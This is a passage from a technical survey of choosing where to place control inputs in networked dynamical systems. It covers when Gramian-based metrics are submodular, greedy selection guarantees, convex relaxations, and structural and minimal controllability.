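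The entries of the Gramians explain the jump. Input 2 affects only the second state, so alone it leaves the smallest eigenvalue at zero. Adding input 3 makes all three states reachable, but its Gramian has an entry of only 0.005 for the first state, against 0.122 for the third. The smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than any diagonal entry, so the first state keeps the metric below 0.005 however well input 3 moves the third. Input 1 contributes 0.056 to the first state. With input 1 in place, the hardest direction to reach is one in which the first and third states move opposite ways, and input 3 helps a great deal in that direction.

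An input can therefore seem nearly useless until another input covers a different weak direction. Because greedy selection evaluates one input at a time, it may reject two inputs that are valuable only together. In the same network, an input's gain can also shrink as others are added. Input 3 adds 0.037 when only input 1 is in place, and 0.033 when inputs 1 and 2 both are.

### Costs of feedback control

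Many controllers hold a system near its normal condition rather than drive it from rest to a target, and engineers score them with a running cost. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard design, chooses the inputs that minimise the sum of x′Qx + u′Ru over T time steps plus a final penalty on the state, where Q weights deviations and R weights effort. Summers (2016), in *Actuator placement in networks using optimal control performance metrics*, asked whether the best achievable cost, averaged over random starting states, has diminishing returns as inputs are added.

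Submodularity seemed plausible, as Summers says, because each input adds a positive semidefinite term inside a matrix inverse, like k in 1/(1 + k), which falls more slowly as k grows. The average energy has the same form, and the regulator cost fails to be submodular in the same way. Summers's counterexample has two states, two time steps, one candidate input at each state, and a matrix A with rows (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1).

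| Inputs | Cost |
|---|---|
| none | 5.35 |
| input 1 | 4.31 |
| input 2 | 4.74 |
| both | 3.38 |

Adding input 1 lowers the metric by 1.04 when it is the only input and by 1.36 when input 2 is already in place. In many other cases the reduction shrinks as inputs are added, so the metric is in general neither submodular nor supermodular.

The same example shows that three related costs can also violate diminishing returns. One adds random disturbances to the system, another adds an attacker who injects signals, and the third adds both. When the disturbances are weak enough and the attacker's signals are penalized heavily enough, each cost is close enough to the regulator's that the violation remains. In a related problem, where the controller must choose which inputs to use over time, Ballotta and colleagues also report that the cost with random disturbances does not have diminishing returns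 in general.

Summers finds conditions under which all four cost functions are modular, so sorting the inputs by their individual values gives an optimal choice. There must be only one time step, Q and R must both be the identity, and each input must act on a single state. If there is an attacker, the attacker must also be able to push every state separately, and the penalty on the attacker's effort must be high enough. Summers calls the conditions quite restrictive, and they exclude most network behavior because one step leaves no time for an effect to travel along a link and combine with the effect of another input.

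He also tried greedy selection without a guarantee, choosing 10 of 25 inputs in 100 random networks. Greedy selection had an average regulator cost of 52.4, compared with 54.5 for a convex relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no choices with an easier continuous problem. Greedy selection took about a third of a second per network, while the relaxation took 20 seconds. These results don't measure how far greedy selection was from the best placement.

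### Why concavity is not enough

All of these metrics except the rank are concave functions of the Gramian, but concavity does not guarantee diminishing returns when the inputs add matrices instead of numbers. If each input adds a fixed non-negative number to a total, any concave function of that total has diminishing returns. Cortesi and colleagues warned against extending this rule to matrices and gave the smallest eigenvalue as a counterexample. Their own theorem that average energy has diminishing returns was later shown to be false, which makes average energy a second counterexample.

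Concavity concerns repeated steps in the same direction, so it guarantees that an exact duplicate of an input never adds more than the original did. Submodularity also restricts the effect of adding two different matrices, which is the case for complementary inputs.

A condition that does work was already available in *Approximation of a Maximum-Submodular-Coverage problem involving spectral functions* (Sagnol, 2010), which studies how to select experiments that give accurate estimates. Each experiment, like each control input, adds a positive semidefinite matrix to a sum. Suppose a metric applies a function f to every eigenvalue of that sum and adds up the results. Sagnol proves that the metric is submodular if the derivative of f reverses the order of positive definite matrices.

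For log det W, f(x) is log x, and its derivative, 1/x, reverses the order. For average energy, f(x) is −1/x, and its derivative, 1/x², may not reverse it. The condition does not apply to the smallest eigenvalue, which is not a sum of this kind.

Sagnol's result also covers tr(W^p), the sum of the eigenvalues of W, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 this is the trace, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the rank. At p = ½ it is the sum of the half-axis lengths of the ellipsoid of reachable states. This score is submodular and finite even if the inputs miss some directions, so it needs neither base inputs nor an added εI. However, it gives less weight to weak directions than log det does. In the worked example with base Gramian I, the duplicates b₁ and b₂ score 4, while b₁ and b₃ score only 3.65.

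For negative powers, the natural metric is −tr(W^(−q)) with q > 0, and q = 1 gives average energy. The metric's derivative contains x^(−(q + 1)), which does not reverse the matrix order for any q > 0. The log determinant is the limit as q approaches 0, so it puts the most weight on weak directions of all the power metrics that meet Sagnol's condition.

### When the failing metrics do behave

Good base inputs cannot rescue the average energy for every possible list of candidates. In the network with A = −½I, let W be the Gramian already in place and let p and q be two weak inputs. To leading order, the improvement from adding both exceeds the sum of their separate improvements by

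−2 (p′W⁻¹q)(p′W⁻²q).

This is positive whenever the two bracketed products have opposite signs, and such p and q exist unless W is a multiple of the identity. Any condition that restores diminishing returns must therefore also restrict the candidates.

One such condition is that all the Gramians are diagonal in the same coordinates. Average energy is then a sum of separate terms 1/wᵢ, and each input adds a fixed amount to each wᵢ, so the rule for ordinary numbers applies. No input has side effects for another to cancel. The worked example with b₁, b₂ and b₃ meets this condition, but in a connected network an input at one node usually disturbs several modes at once, so the condition will rarely hold exactly.

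The worst-case metric fails to be submodular even with diagonal Gramians, as in the worked example. It is modular, however, if a single unit vector v remains the hardest direction for every placement the budget allows. The metric then equals v′Wv, and choosing the candidates with the largest v′W(b)v gives the optimum. An operator who knows of one severe bottleneck may be close to this situation, at least until the chosen inputs relieve it.

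When there is only one outcome to steer, CWC′ is a single number and both metrics increase with it. Sorting the candidates is therefore exactly optimal for both metrics, as it is for the log determinant.

Outside these cases, a common workaround is to maximise the log determinant instead. Chamon, Pappas and Ribeiro (2019), in *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection*, discuss this substitution in the dual problem of choosing sensors, where the mean-square and worst-case estimation errors also lack the needed property. They note that optimising the log determinant is not equivalent to minimising the mean-square error.

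The two goals can also rank inputs very differently. Suppose W is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. An input that raises the 1 to 2 doubles the determinant and cuts tr(W⁻¹) by 0.5. An input that raises the 10 to 25 multiplies the determinant by 2.5 but cuts tr(W⁻¹) by only 0.06. The second input raises the log determinant more, although the first cuts average energy by more than eight times as much.

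The alternative is to keep the original metric and measure how far it departs from diminishing returns, as Chamon and colleagues do for sensors and Summers and Kamgarpour do for inputs. Their bound always gives greedy selection some guarantee for average energy with base inputs, but it gives none for the worst-case metric unless every candidate could make the network controllable on its own.

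## How close does greedy selection come to the best placement?

Greedy selection can miss the best placement even in a network with two states. Suppose A = −½I, the base Gramian is again I, and two inputs are to be chosen from c₁ = (2, 0), c₂ = (0, 2) and c₃ = (1.45, 1.45). Alone, c₃ raises det W from 1 to 5.2, while c₁ and c₂ each raise it to 5. Greedy selection therefore takes c₃ first, then adds c₁ or c₂, and ends with a determinant of 17.6. The best placement is c₁ and c₂, with a determinant of 25. Greedy selection raises log det W by 2.87 out of a possible 3.22, or 89 per cent.

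In *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved the general guarantee of about 63 per cent for submodular metrics that never fall when inputs are added.

### Each step closes part of the gap

Let O be the best placement of k inputs and S the greedy placement after some number of steps. The gap between their scores is f(O) − f(S). Extra inputs never lower the metric, so adding all the members of O missing from S would raise the score by at least the gap. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of these members to S separately sum to at least their joint gain. There are at most k of them, so at least one would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. Greedy selection adds the candidate with the largest gain, so its next step also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

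After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, a bound also derived in *The greedy algorithm for monotone submodular maximization*. This fraction is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. The guarantee is 75 per cent for two inputs, 67 per cent for five and 65 per cent for ten, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as k grows. Laitila and Moilanen (2015), in *New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions*, improve the guarantee for budgets that cover at least half of the candidates. Rules about which candidates may be chosen together can weaken the guarantee.

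The percentage refers to the gain over the starting set, f(O) − f(∅), where ∅ is the placement with only the base inputs. The log determinant can be negative, so a percentage of the score itself would mean little.

By the same argument, if greedy selection continues to 2k inputs, at most 1/e² of the gap is left, so it achieves at least 86 per cent of what the best k inputs would.

*Greedy Algorithms for Cardinality-Constrained Submodular Maximization* (Lyu, 2026) formalises this proof in Isabelle/HOL, a computer system that verifies each logical step. The formal proof assumes submodularity, so it would not have caught the error in the average-energy theorem.

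A better general guarantee would require far more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, study procedures that start from every set of q inputs and complete each one greedily. With M candidates and a fixed number of inputs to choose, this takes on the order of M^(q+1) computations. They prove that no algorithm limited to that order of computations can give a better guarantee. For ten inputs, starting from each candidate in turn (q = 1) raises the guarantee from 65 to 69 per cent. Starting from every set of five raises it to 84 per cent, but the 2,701 candidate links of the European grid form about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ such sets.

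Summers and colleagues also cite a later result that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat 1 − 1/e unless P = NP. Both limits apply to submodular functions as a class, so they do not rule out a better guarantee for the log determinant of a Gramian, which has much more structure than an arbitrary submodular function.

### What 63 per cent of a logarithm is worth

Suppose the best placement multiplies the determinant of the base Gramian by 1,000. Its gain is log 1,000 = 6.91. Greedy selection is guaranteed at least 63.2 per cent of that gain, or 4.37, which corresponds to a factor of about 79. The greedy placement could therefore have a determinant almost 13 times smaller than the best one. If the best factor is a million, the guaranteed factor is about 6,200, or 161 times smaller. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*,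 warn that a guarantee for the logarithm of a determinant does not carry over to the determinant itself.

The effect of a 13-fold shortfall depends on how it is distributed across the eigenvalues of W, which the guarantee does not specify. If it were spread evenly over the 148 directions of the European grid model, it would reduce each eigenvalue by less than 2 per cent. If it all fell on one eigenvector, moving the grid in that direction would take 13 times the energy.

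### Two numbers for metrics that are not submodular

The proof uses submodularity only once, to show that the individual gains of the missing inputs add up to at least their joint gain. If they add up to at least a known fraction of it, most of the argument survives. This fraction is the submodularity ratio γ, the largest number for which

the sum of the gains of the members of Ω at S ≥ γ × the joint gain of Ω at S

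holds for every placement S and every set Ω of further candidates. Each greedy step then closes at least γ/k of the gap, which gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ). For a metric that never falls when inputs are added, γ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the metric is submodular.

In the five-node counterexample from the correction by Summers and colleagues, nodes 3 and 5 already have inputs. Adding input 2 reduces tr(W⁻¹) by 127, adding input 4 reduces it by 95, and adding both reduces it by 289. The individual reductions sum to 222, so γ for average energy in that network is at most 222/289, or about 0.77.

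The curvature α measures how much an input's gain can shrink when other inputs join the placement. It is the smallest number for which every input always keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of its gain. If α = 0, gains never shrink and the metric is supermodular. If α = 1, some input can lose all of its gain. Low curvature helps greedy selection because early choices then do little to reduce the gains from later ones.

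Bian and colleagues combine the two numbers. Greedy selection always achieves at least

(1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ))

of the largest possible gain, with the limit γ when α = 0.

| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| γ = 0.5 | 39% | 44% | 50% |
| γ = 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10% |

When γ is small, low curvature hardly improves the guarantee. When γ = 0 there is none at all.

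The proof uses a linear program for each possible overlap between the greedy placement and the best one, and shows that the worst case is no overlap. Bian and colleagues also construct functions, for every positive γ and every α, on which greedy selection does exactly as badly as the finite-budget version of the bound allows. In these functions, some elements outside the best set offer the same gain as its members at every step, so greedy selection may never pick a member of the best set. A better guarantee would therefore need more information about the metric than γ and α.

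For a submodular metric, the curvature α is easy to compute by comparing each candidate's gain when it is added first with its gain when it is added last. In the worked example with b₁, b₂ and b₃, the largest proportional drop in log determinant gain is from 1.61 to 0.59, which gives α = 0.63 and raises the guarantee to 74 per cent. For a metric that is not submodular, finding γ or α exactly can require checking exponentially many pairs of placements.

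### What the Gramians say about γ and α

Summers and Kamgarpour avoid that search by bounding both numbers with a few eigenvalues and traces. For average energy, adding an input b raises the eigenvalues of the Gramian by a total of tr W(b). Raising an eigenvalue from λ to λ′ saves (λ′ − λ)/(λλ′). With base inputs that make the system controllable, every eigenvalue lies between the smallest eigenvalue of W₀ and the largest eigenvalue of the Gramian with all candidates installed, W(V). This limits how much the saving from an input can vary, and it follows that γ ≥ q and α ≤ 1 − q, where

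q = (smallest tr W(b) / largest tr W(b)) × (smallest eigenvalue of W₀ / largest eigenvalue of W(V))².

Summers and Kamgarpour print a slightly different formula, which replaces the smallest eigenvalue of W₀ with the smallest eigenvalue that can result after one candidate is added to the base inputs. Their proof overlooks the case where no candidate has been added, and the printed limit on α can fail. Consider a single state with A = −½, where one base input and two candidates each add 1 to the Gramian. A candidate lowers the metric by 1/2 when added first and by 1/6 when added second, so α is 2/3, but the printed formula gives a limit of 5/9. With W₀ in the formula, the proof is correct and the limit is 8/9.

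Because q is positive, greedy selection always has some guarantee for average energy, but the guarantee can be very small. In the worked example, the traces differ by a factor of 4 and the eigenvalues by a factor of 9, so q = 1/(4 × 9²) = 1/324. The guarantee is only 0.3 per cent, although greedy selection on average energy finds the best placement, b₁ and b₃. In large networks the smallest eigenvalue of W₀ is often tiny compared with the largest eigenvalue of W(V), and the formula squares their ratio. The bound is therefore of little use for predicting how well greedy selection will do.

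For the worst-case metric, the corresponding bound is

γ ≥ smallest eigenvalue of any W(b) / largest eigenvalue of any W(b),

and α is at most 1 minus the same ratio. The bound follows from Weyl's inequality, a standard result which implies that adding W(b) raises the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian by at least the smallest eigenvalue of W(b) and at most the largest. If b cannot steer the whole network alone, W(b) has a zero eigenvalue. One such candidate is enough to reduce the bound to γ ≥ 0, which is no information. Base inputs do not help, because the bound involves the Gramian of each candidate by itself. Summers and Kamgarpour call it unreasonable to require that every candidate make a large sparse network controllable.

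A sharper proof could not always fix this, because γ can be zero. In the worked example, none of the three inputs raises this metric on its own in the first round, but b₁ and b₃ together raise it by 1, so γ = 0. Greedy selection still succeeds there, because whichever input it takes first, it reaches a placement with smallest eigenvalue 2 in the second round.

Greedy selection can fail completely on a system with three states when the metric is the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue. Let A = −½I and W₀ = I, and let the candidates be a unit input to each state plus a duplicate of the input to the first. With a budget of three, the best placement drives every state and raises the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 2. All gains are zero in the first two rounds, so greedy selection may choose the two identical inputs. The third choice then leaves one state without an input, and the smallest eigenvalue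 stays at 1.

### Trials on random systems

Summers and colleagues tested greedy selection on a random stable system with 25 states, choosing seven inputs from 25 candidates, one at each state. They scored all 480,700 placements by the log determinant. The greedy placement reached about 99 per cent of the best score and beat 99.93 per cent of the placements, so about 340 did as well or better. The guarantee was no help in this case, because every set of seven inputs scored above 63 per cent of the optimum and even a random choice would have met it.

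They then repeated the test on 500 random systems, and greedy selection beat at least 99.5 per cent of all placements each time. For the log determinant, at least on systems of this size, this is much stronger evidence than the theorem provides.

In another comparison, they chose seven of 25 inputs greedily with each continuous metric and averaged the eigenvalues of W over 10,000 random systems. The trace metric produced the largest top eigenvalues but did little to raise the small ones. The log determinant and average-energy metrics gave similar results to each other, with larger small eigenvalues. Greedy selection on the worst-case metric gave a slightly *lower* smallest eigenvalue than greedy selection on average energy. The paper suggests that the worst-case metric's lack of submodularity may be the cause, but average energy also lacks it. A more likely explanation is that adding any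 single input often barely changes the smallest eigenvalue, which leaves little basis for choosing inputs in the early rounds. Someone who cares about the hardest direction to control may therefore do better by optimising average energy greedily and checking the smallest eigenvalue at the end.

Summers and Kamgarpour tested the two metrics that are not submodular, choosing 4 inputs from 16, which leaves only 1,820 placements to check. They generated 500 instances of each of several network types, including random stable systems, Erdős–Rényi networks, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, and Barabási–Albert networks, in which new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones. Greedy selection averaged more than 90 per cent of the optimum on both metrics and often found the optimum itself. The paper does not report the worst instance, so greedy selection may have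 done poorly on some networks.

For networks with 50 nodes, they estimated γ and α for average energy from 5,000 random pairs of subsets per network type. The last column below gives the guarantee that would follow if the smallest γ and the largest α in each sample were the true values.

| Network | Smallest γ | Largest α | Average α | Implied guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 1 | 0.72 | 0.010 | 71% |
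| Barabási–Albert | 1 | 0.66 | 0.009 | 73% |
| L-shaped mesh | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 63% |

The sample contained no violation of submodularity, so violations are probably rare in such networks. However, γ could still be below 1, because it depends on the worst of roughly 10³⁰ pairs. Summers and Kamgarpour remark that a curvature of 0.01, which is close to their averages, would guarantee 99.5 per cent of the optimum. But the theorem requires the largest curvature, which lowers the implied guarantee to between 63 and 73 per cent. The averages may still help explain why greedy selection does so well in practice, since they suggest that most inputs hardly affect each other's gains.

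Results from experimental design support the same conclusion. Bian and colleagues study a score they call Bayesian A-optimality, which has the same form as average energy in a network with A = −½I and a multiple of the identity as base Gramian. They tested greedy selection on 14 data points from a Boston housing dataset, few enough to check every subset, and it was close to optimal. They measured γ only at the sets that greedy selection passes through, which is enough for their theorem, and found it close to 1.

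### Checking a single placement

A designer usually wants to know how good one placement is on one network. For a submodular metric, the gains computed during the greedy run give an upper bound on the best possible score. For any set S of inputs, no placement of k inputs can score more than f(S) plus the k largest gains from adding a single input to S. In the example that opened this section, the two largest first-round gains are 1.65 and 1.61, so no pair can gain more than 3.26. Greedy selection gained 2.87, so it achieved at least 88 per cent of the optimum. The true figure is 89 per cent, while the general guarantee for two inputs is only 75 per cent.

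Testing whether swapping a chosen input for one that was left out raises the score also takes little computation. In the same example, swapping c₃ for whichever of c₁ and c₂ was left out gives the best placement.

Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the best placement's score, even for metrics that are not submodular. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of each input with a fraction between 0 and 1, and the fractions must add up to at most k. Standard solvers can find the best fractions for every metric except the rank, because the others are concave in the Gramian. Every real placement also satisfies these constraints, so none can score higher than the relaxed optimum.

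In the opening example, the relaxation takes 94 per cent each of c₁ and c₂ and 12 per cent of c₃, and its determinant is 25.06, just above the true optimum of 25. For the worst-case metric in the original worked example, the relaxed optimum is 2. The placement b₁ and b₃ reaches that value, which proves that it is optimal even though γ = 0.

The fractions must still be converted into a placement. *Optimal Fiducial Marker Placement for Satellite Proximity Operations Using Observability Gramians* (2025) relaxes the equivalent sensor problem for the smallest eigenvalue in this way and notes that the result is generally sub-optimal. *Time-Varying Sensor and Actuator Selection for Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses two convex methods to bound the optimum from above and below, and derives its selections from both solutions.

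A placement that falls far short of the relaxed optimum may still be good, because the relaxed optimum may be out of reach. *Optimal Actuator Design across Ranks and Control Horizons* (2026) studies a related problem in which the designer freely chooses a limited number of input directions, under a fixed total gain, to maximise the smallest eigenvalue. The relaxed benchmark removes the limit on the number of directions. The paper finds that even the best design with fewer directions than states can retain only a vanishing fraction of that benchmark.

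Relaxations are also slow. Bian and colleagues compared greedy selection with a relaxation solved by semidefinite programming, which optimises over positive semidefinite matrices. For 80 candidate experiments with 60 features each, greedy selection took 0.28 seconds and the relaxation took 95 seconds. For 250 experiments with 120 features, the times were 10.6 seconds and about 65 minutes. The greedy choices scored as well as the relaxation's or better. On problems of this size, the relaxation is more useful as an occasional check on greedy selection than as a replacement for it.

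### Computing cost

Greedy selection needs fewer than kM evaluations of the metric to choose k inputs from M candidates. Separate processors can compute the candidates' Gramians in advance. In large networks, the Gramian of a single input b is often close to a matrix VV′, where V has only a few columns. Adding b to the set S then raises the log determinant by about log det(I + V′W(S)⁻¹V). Summers and colleagues recommend this kind of shortcut because the matrix in this determinant has only as many rows as V has columns, which may be a handful instead of thousands.

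Lazy evaluation reduces the number of gains to compute. Under submodularity, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain. The method keeps the candidates sorted by their latest known gains and updates only the one at the top. If that candidate stays on top after the update, no other can beat it, and the round ends. Summers and colleagues, who credit the method to Minoux, say it can speed up selection by orders of magnitude. Lyu's formal proof also covers a lazy version, which has the same guarantee as the ordinary procedure.

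Lazy evaluation is risky with average energy because a gain computed earlier may be too low. In the five-node counterexample, a lazy procedure that has just added input 4 could skip input 2 because input 2's stored saving of 127 is out of date.

A third method evaluates only a random sample of candidates in each round. According to *Lazier than Lazy Greedy*, samples of (M/k) log(1/ε) candidates are enough to guarantee 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum on average. The total is about M log(1/ε) evaluations however many links are chosen, or about 12,400 for the European grid with ε = 0.01. Ordinary greedy selection needs 26,965 evaluations for ten links and about 265,000 for a hundred, so sampling helps mainly when many links are chosen.

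### Drawing placements at random

Greedy selection returns one placement, while Kazma and Taha (2026), in *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control*, draw many at random from a determinantal point process. This is a probability distribution over subsets in which a subset's probability is proportional to the determinant of the submatrix formed by the corresponding rows and columns of a fixed matrix. Similar rows make the determinant small, so a draw rarely contains two nodes that duplicate each other.

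For inputs, the fixed matrix is the Gramian W of the network with an input at every node. Kazma and Taha point out that its submatrix for a set of nodes S differs from W(S), the Gramian with inputs at those nodes alone. The submatrix has the advantage that its log determinant is finite for every set of nodes, even when inputs at those nodes alone would leave the network uncontrollable. But it measures how easily inputs at all nodes can move the chosen nodes, whereas a designer wants to know how easily inputs at the chosen nodes can move the whole network.

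The node that is easiest to move can be the worst place for an input. In the three-node chain that illustrated the rank metric, the third node is the easiest to move when every node has an input, because the effects of all three inputs reach it. With equal link strengths and discrete time steps, it has the largest diagonal entry in W, so this method favours it over the others, even though an input there steers only one direction out of three.

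The method gives fairly good placements on its own score. Kazma and Taha drew 500 samples for each combination of network and budget (5 to 20 nodes). The samples reached 63 to 84 per cent of the greedy score for sensors in networks of 122 to 200 nodes, and 77 to 95 per cent for inputs on a 100-node grid with some links removed. After one initial computation per network, a sample took 1 to 10 milliseconds, compared with 4 to 24 milliseconds for a greedy run.

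The samples provide varied alternatives to the greedy placement, but they are not a substitute for it. In the sensor networks, all 500 samples were different, and together they included every node. When one to three of the ten nodes in a greedy placement failed, replacing them with nodes from the stored samples gave at least 94 per cent of the score that a new greedy run would have achieved.

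## How few inputs are enough to steer a system?

A designer can fix the goal and look for the fewest inputs that achieve it, instead of finding the best placement for a fixed number of inputs. The smallest number depends heavily on the goal. One input is often enough to make a network controllable, but keeping the control energy within reasonable limits can take many more. If the goal is to reach one particular state, even roughly estimating the smallest number can be computationally intractable.

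### Counting inputs from the wiring alone

People often know which nodes of a network affect each other but not how strongly. Structural controllability, introduced by Lin in 1974, depends only on which entries of A and B are zero. A pattern of zero and non-zero entries is structurally controllable if at least one choice of values for the non-zero entries makes the system controllable. Almost every other choice then works too, because controllability fails only where certain polynomials in those entries equal zero, and this has probability zero for randomly drawn values.

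Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this idea to food webs, power grids, electronic circuits and other networks in a 2011 paper in *Nature*. They looked for the smallest number of independent input signals needed to control each network, which they called the number of driver nodes. Their method finds a maximum matching, the largest set of links in which no two share a start node or an end node. Each node where no matching link ends needs its own signal. If there is no such node, one signal is enough. They concluded that the number of driver nodes depends on how the links are distributed among the nodes, and that networks with very uneven distributions need signals for a large fraction of their nodes.

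If a hub affects three other nodes and there are no other links, the network needs three signals. All three links start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them, which leaves the hub and two of the other nodes unmatched. A signal at the hub cannot steer any two of the other nodes independently, because if ẋ₂ = a₂x₁ and ẋ₃ = a₃x₁, then a₃x₂ − a₂x₃ stays constant whatever the signal.

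In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (2011), Cowan, Chastain and colleagues accept this mathematics but object to an assumption behind the counts. The network data contained no entries for the nodes' own dynamics, so in the model each node keeps its state unless another node changes it. But in real systems, animals die, molecules degrade and neurons return to their resting activity.

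If the three outer nodes decay at different rates, they respond to the hub at different speeds, and one input at the hub controls the whole network. In any network, a decay term acts as a link from a node to itself. No two of these self-links share a start or an end, so if every node has one, they form a matching that reaches every node. One signal is then enough, although it may have to enter at several nodes, because every node must be downstream of an entry point.

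Cowan and colleagues concede that ignoring decay may be reasonable for control on timescales much faster than the nodes' own dynamics. But the minimum number of inputs can fall from a large fraction of the nodes to one when some decay terms change from zero to tiny values, so it is a weak basis for deciding how many inputs to install. They also say that relying on a single input is neither reasonable nor practical for real networks, and suggest measuring how close a system is to being uncontrollable, for example with the Gramian.

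One input can be enough to make a system controllable, yet steering the system with it can take a lot of energy. For example, let two unconnected nodes receive the same signal u, with ẋ₁ = −x₁ + u and ẋ₂ = −qx₂ + u. This system is controllable for any positive q other than 1. The least energy needed to move the first state by one unit and leave the second at zero is 2(1 + q)²/(q − 1)², which is 18 when q = 2, 882 when q = 1.1 and about 81,000 when q = 1.01. With a separate input at the first node, the same move takes energy 2.

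A stricter notion, strong structural controllability, requires the inputs to work for *every* choice of the non-zero values. Ballotta and colleagues describe an exact test for it. The nodes with inputs start black and the rest start white. Whenever a black node has links to exactly one white node, that white node turns black. If the whole network ends up black, the inputs control every system with that pattern of links.

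The test lets the diagonal entries of A take any value, including zero, so its result doesn't depend on assumptions about decay. In the hub example, it requires inputs at the hub and two of the outer nodes, because the outer nodes might all decay at the same rate. So one input is enough for almost all values, but covering every value takes three. Finding the smallest set that passes the test is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast exact method for trees.

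### Every left eigenvector needs an input

If the numbers in A are known, the question has a definite answer. In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2013) looks for an input column b that makes the system controllable with the fewest non-zero entries. Each non-zero entry marks a node that the input acts on directly. In a variant, each chosen node has its own signal. When A has n distinct eigenvalues, both versions need the same number of nodes.

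The solution relies on left eigenvectors, which are non-zero vectors v with v′A = λv′ for some number λ. Multiplying the equation of the system by v′ gives the rate of change of the combination z = v′x:

ż = λz + (v′b)u.

If v′b = 0, the signal u has no effect on z. Controllability therefore requires v′b ≠ 0 for every left eigenvector v. This condition is also sufficient by the Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, a standard result in control theory.

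Take a network of three nodes where A has rows (−2, 0.5, −0.5), (1, −1.5, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5, −2.5). No single node is enough to control this network, even though every node affects every other. The left eigenvectors of A are (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and an input at one node cannot influence a mode whose left eigenvector is zero at that node. Each node has one such mode, but no two nodes share one, so separate inputs at any two nodes are enough.

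| Eigenvalue | Left eigenvector | Nodes it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 |
| −2 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 and 3 |
| −3 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 and 3 |

An input at node 1 has no effect along the second eigenvector. Node 1 pushes nodes 2 and 3 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the sum x₂ + x₃ decays at rate 2 regardless of the signal. Inputs at nodes 2 and 3 each have no effect along one eigenvector, so no single node is enough. Inputs at any two nodes together act along all three eigenvectors, and b = (1, 1, 0) makes the system controllable. The values in b matter only if they cancel, as in b = (1, −1, 0), which gives v′b = 0 for the first eigenvector. Random values avoid this with probability one.

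This network's pattern of links is structurally controllable from one node because all entries of A are non-zero. Almost any small change to the entries would therefore make the network controllable from one node, but steering the sum x₂ + x₃ from node 1 would take enormous energy.

With distinct eigenvalues, the task is to find the smallest set of nodes that includes, for every left eigenvector, at least one node where that eigenvector is nonzero. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard for arbitrary collections of sets. That alone doesn't make the control problem hard, because the eigenvectors are linearly independent, so their sets of nonzero entries can't be arbitrary.

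Olshevsky shows that this restriction doesn't help. Given p sets drawn from m elements, he builds a system with m + p + 1 nodes, one for each element, one for each set and one extra. He first writes down its left eigenvectors:

- For each set, an eigenvector has a 1 at each of the set's elements and the value m + 1 at the set's own node.
- For each element, an eigenvector has a 2 at the element's node and a 1 at the extra node.
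- One last eigenvector involves only the extra node.

The large entries guarantee that the eigenvectors are independent, and the eigenvalues 1, 2, 3 and so on then determine A. The last eigenvector requires an input at the extra node, which also covers all the element eigenvectors. For the remaining set eigenvectors, an input at a set's own node covers only that set's eigenvector, so moving the input to an element of the set never does worse. The system therefore needs inputs at exactly one more node than the number of elements in the smallest hitting set. For the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, the smallest hitting set has two elements, so the resulting eight-node system needs inputs at three nodes, such as 1, 2 and 8.

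The construction also extends a known limit on approximation to this problem. For some constant c > 0, it is NP-hard to find a set of nodes whose size is always within a factor of c log n of the minimum, even when A is symmetric.

### A greedy method that matches the limit

A simple greedy procedure comes as close as this limit allows, up to a constant factor. It starts with b = 0. In each round, it tries a random value in every entry that is still zero and keeps the entry that most increases the rank of the matrix with columns b, Ab, A²b, …, Aⁿ⁻¹b. With distinct eigenvalues, this rank is the number of left eigenvectors that b touches. (A version without random numbers tries the values 1 to 2n + 1 in each entry instead, and at least one of them gives as large an increase as a random value would.)

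The proof follows the one for the 63 per cent guarantee, except that the procedure continues until it has touched every eigenvector. If the best solution uses k nodes, each round touches at least 1/k of the remaining eigenvectors, so none are left after about k log n rounds.

For a large network, a logarithmic factor may be acceptable. If the smallest set has k = 10 nodes out of n = 1,000,000, k log n is about 140, which is still a tiny fraction of the network.

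The procedure did far better in trials than its guarantee. Olshevsky ran it on 10,000 directed Erdős–Rényi networks with up to 100 nodes, where each link was present with probability 2 log n/n. In 9,990 of them it found a vector b with one non-zero entry, and in the other ten it needed two. He had discarded networks with two eigenvalues less than 0.01 apart because his software could not reliably distinguish such close eigenvalues from repeated ones, which can make control with a single signal impossible.

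Random networks probably make the problem look easier than it is, because they have little of the regular structure that lets an eigenvector involve only a few nodes. Ballotta and colleagues give the example of twins, which are two nodes with the same neighbours, in networks whose nodes drift towards the average of their neighbours. The difference between the twins' states evolves without any influence from the rest of the network, so at least one twin must have an input. A network of n nodes can contain up to (n − 1)/2 pairs of twins and still have distinct eigenvalues, so it may need inputs at almost half its nodes.

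### Choosing from a fixed list of candidates

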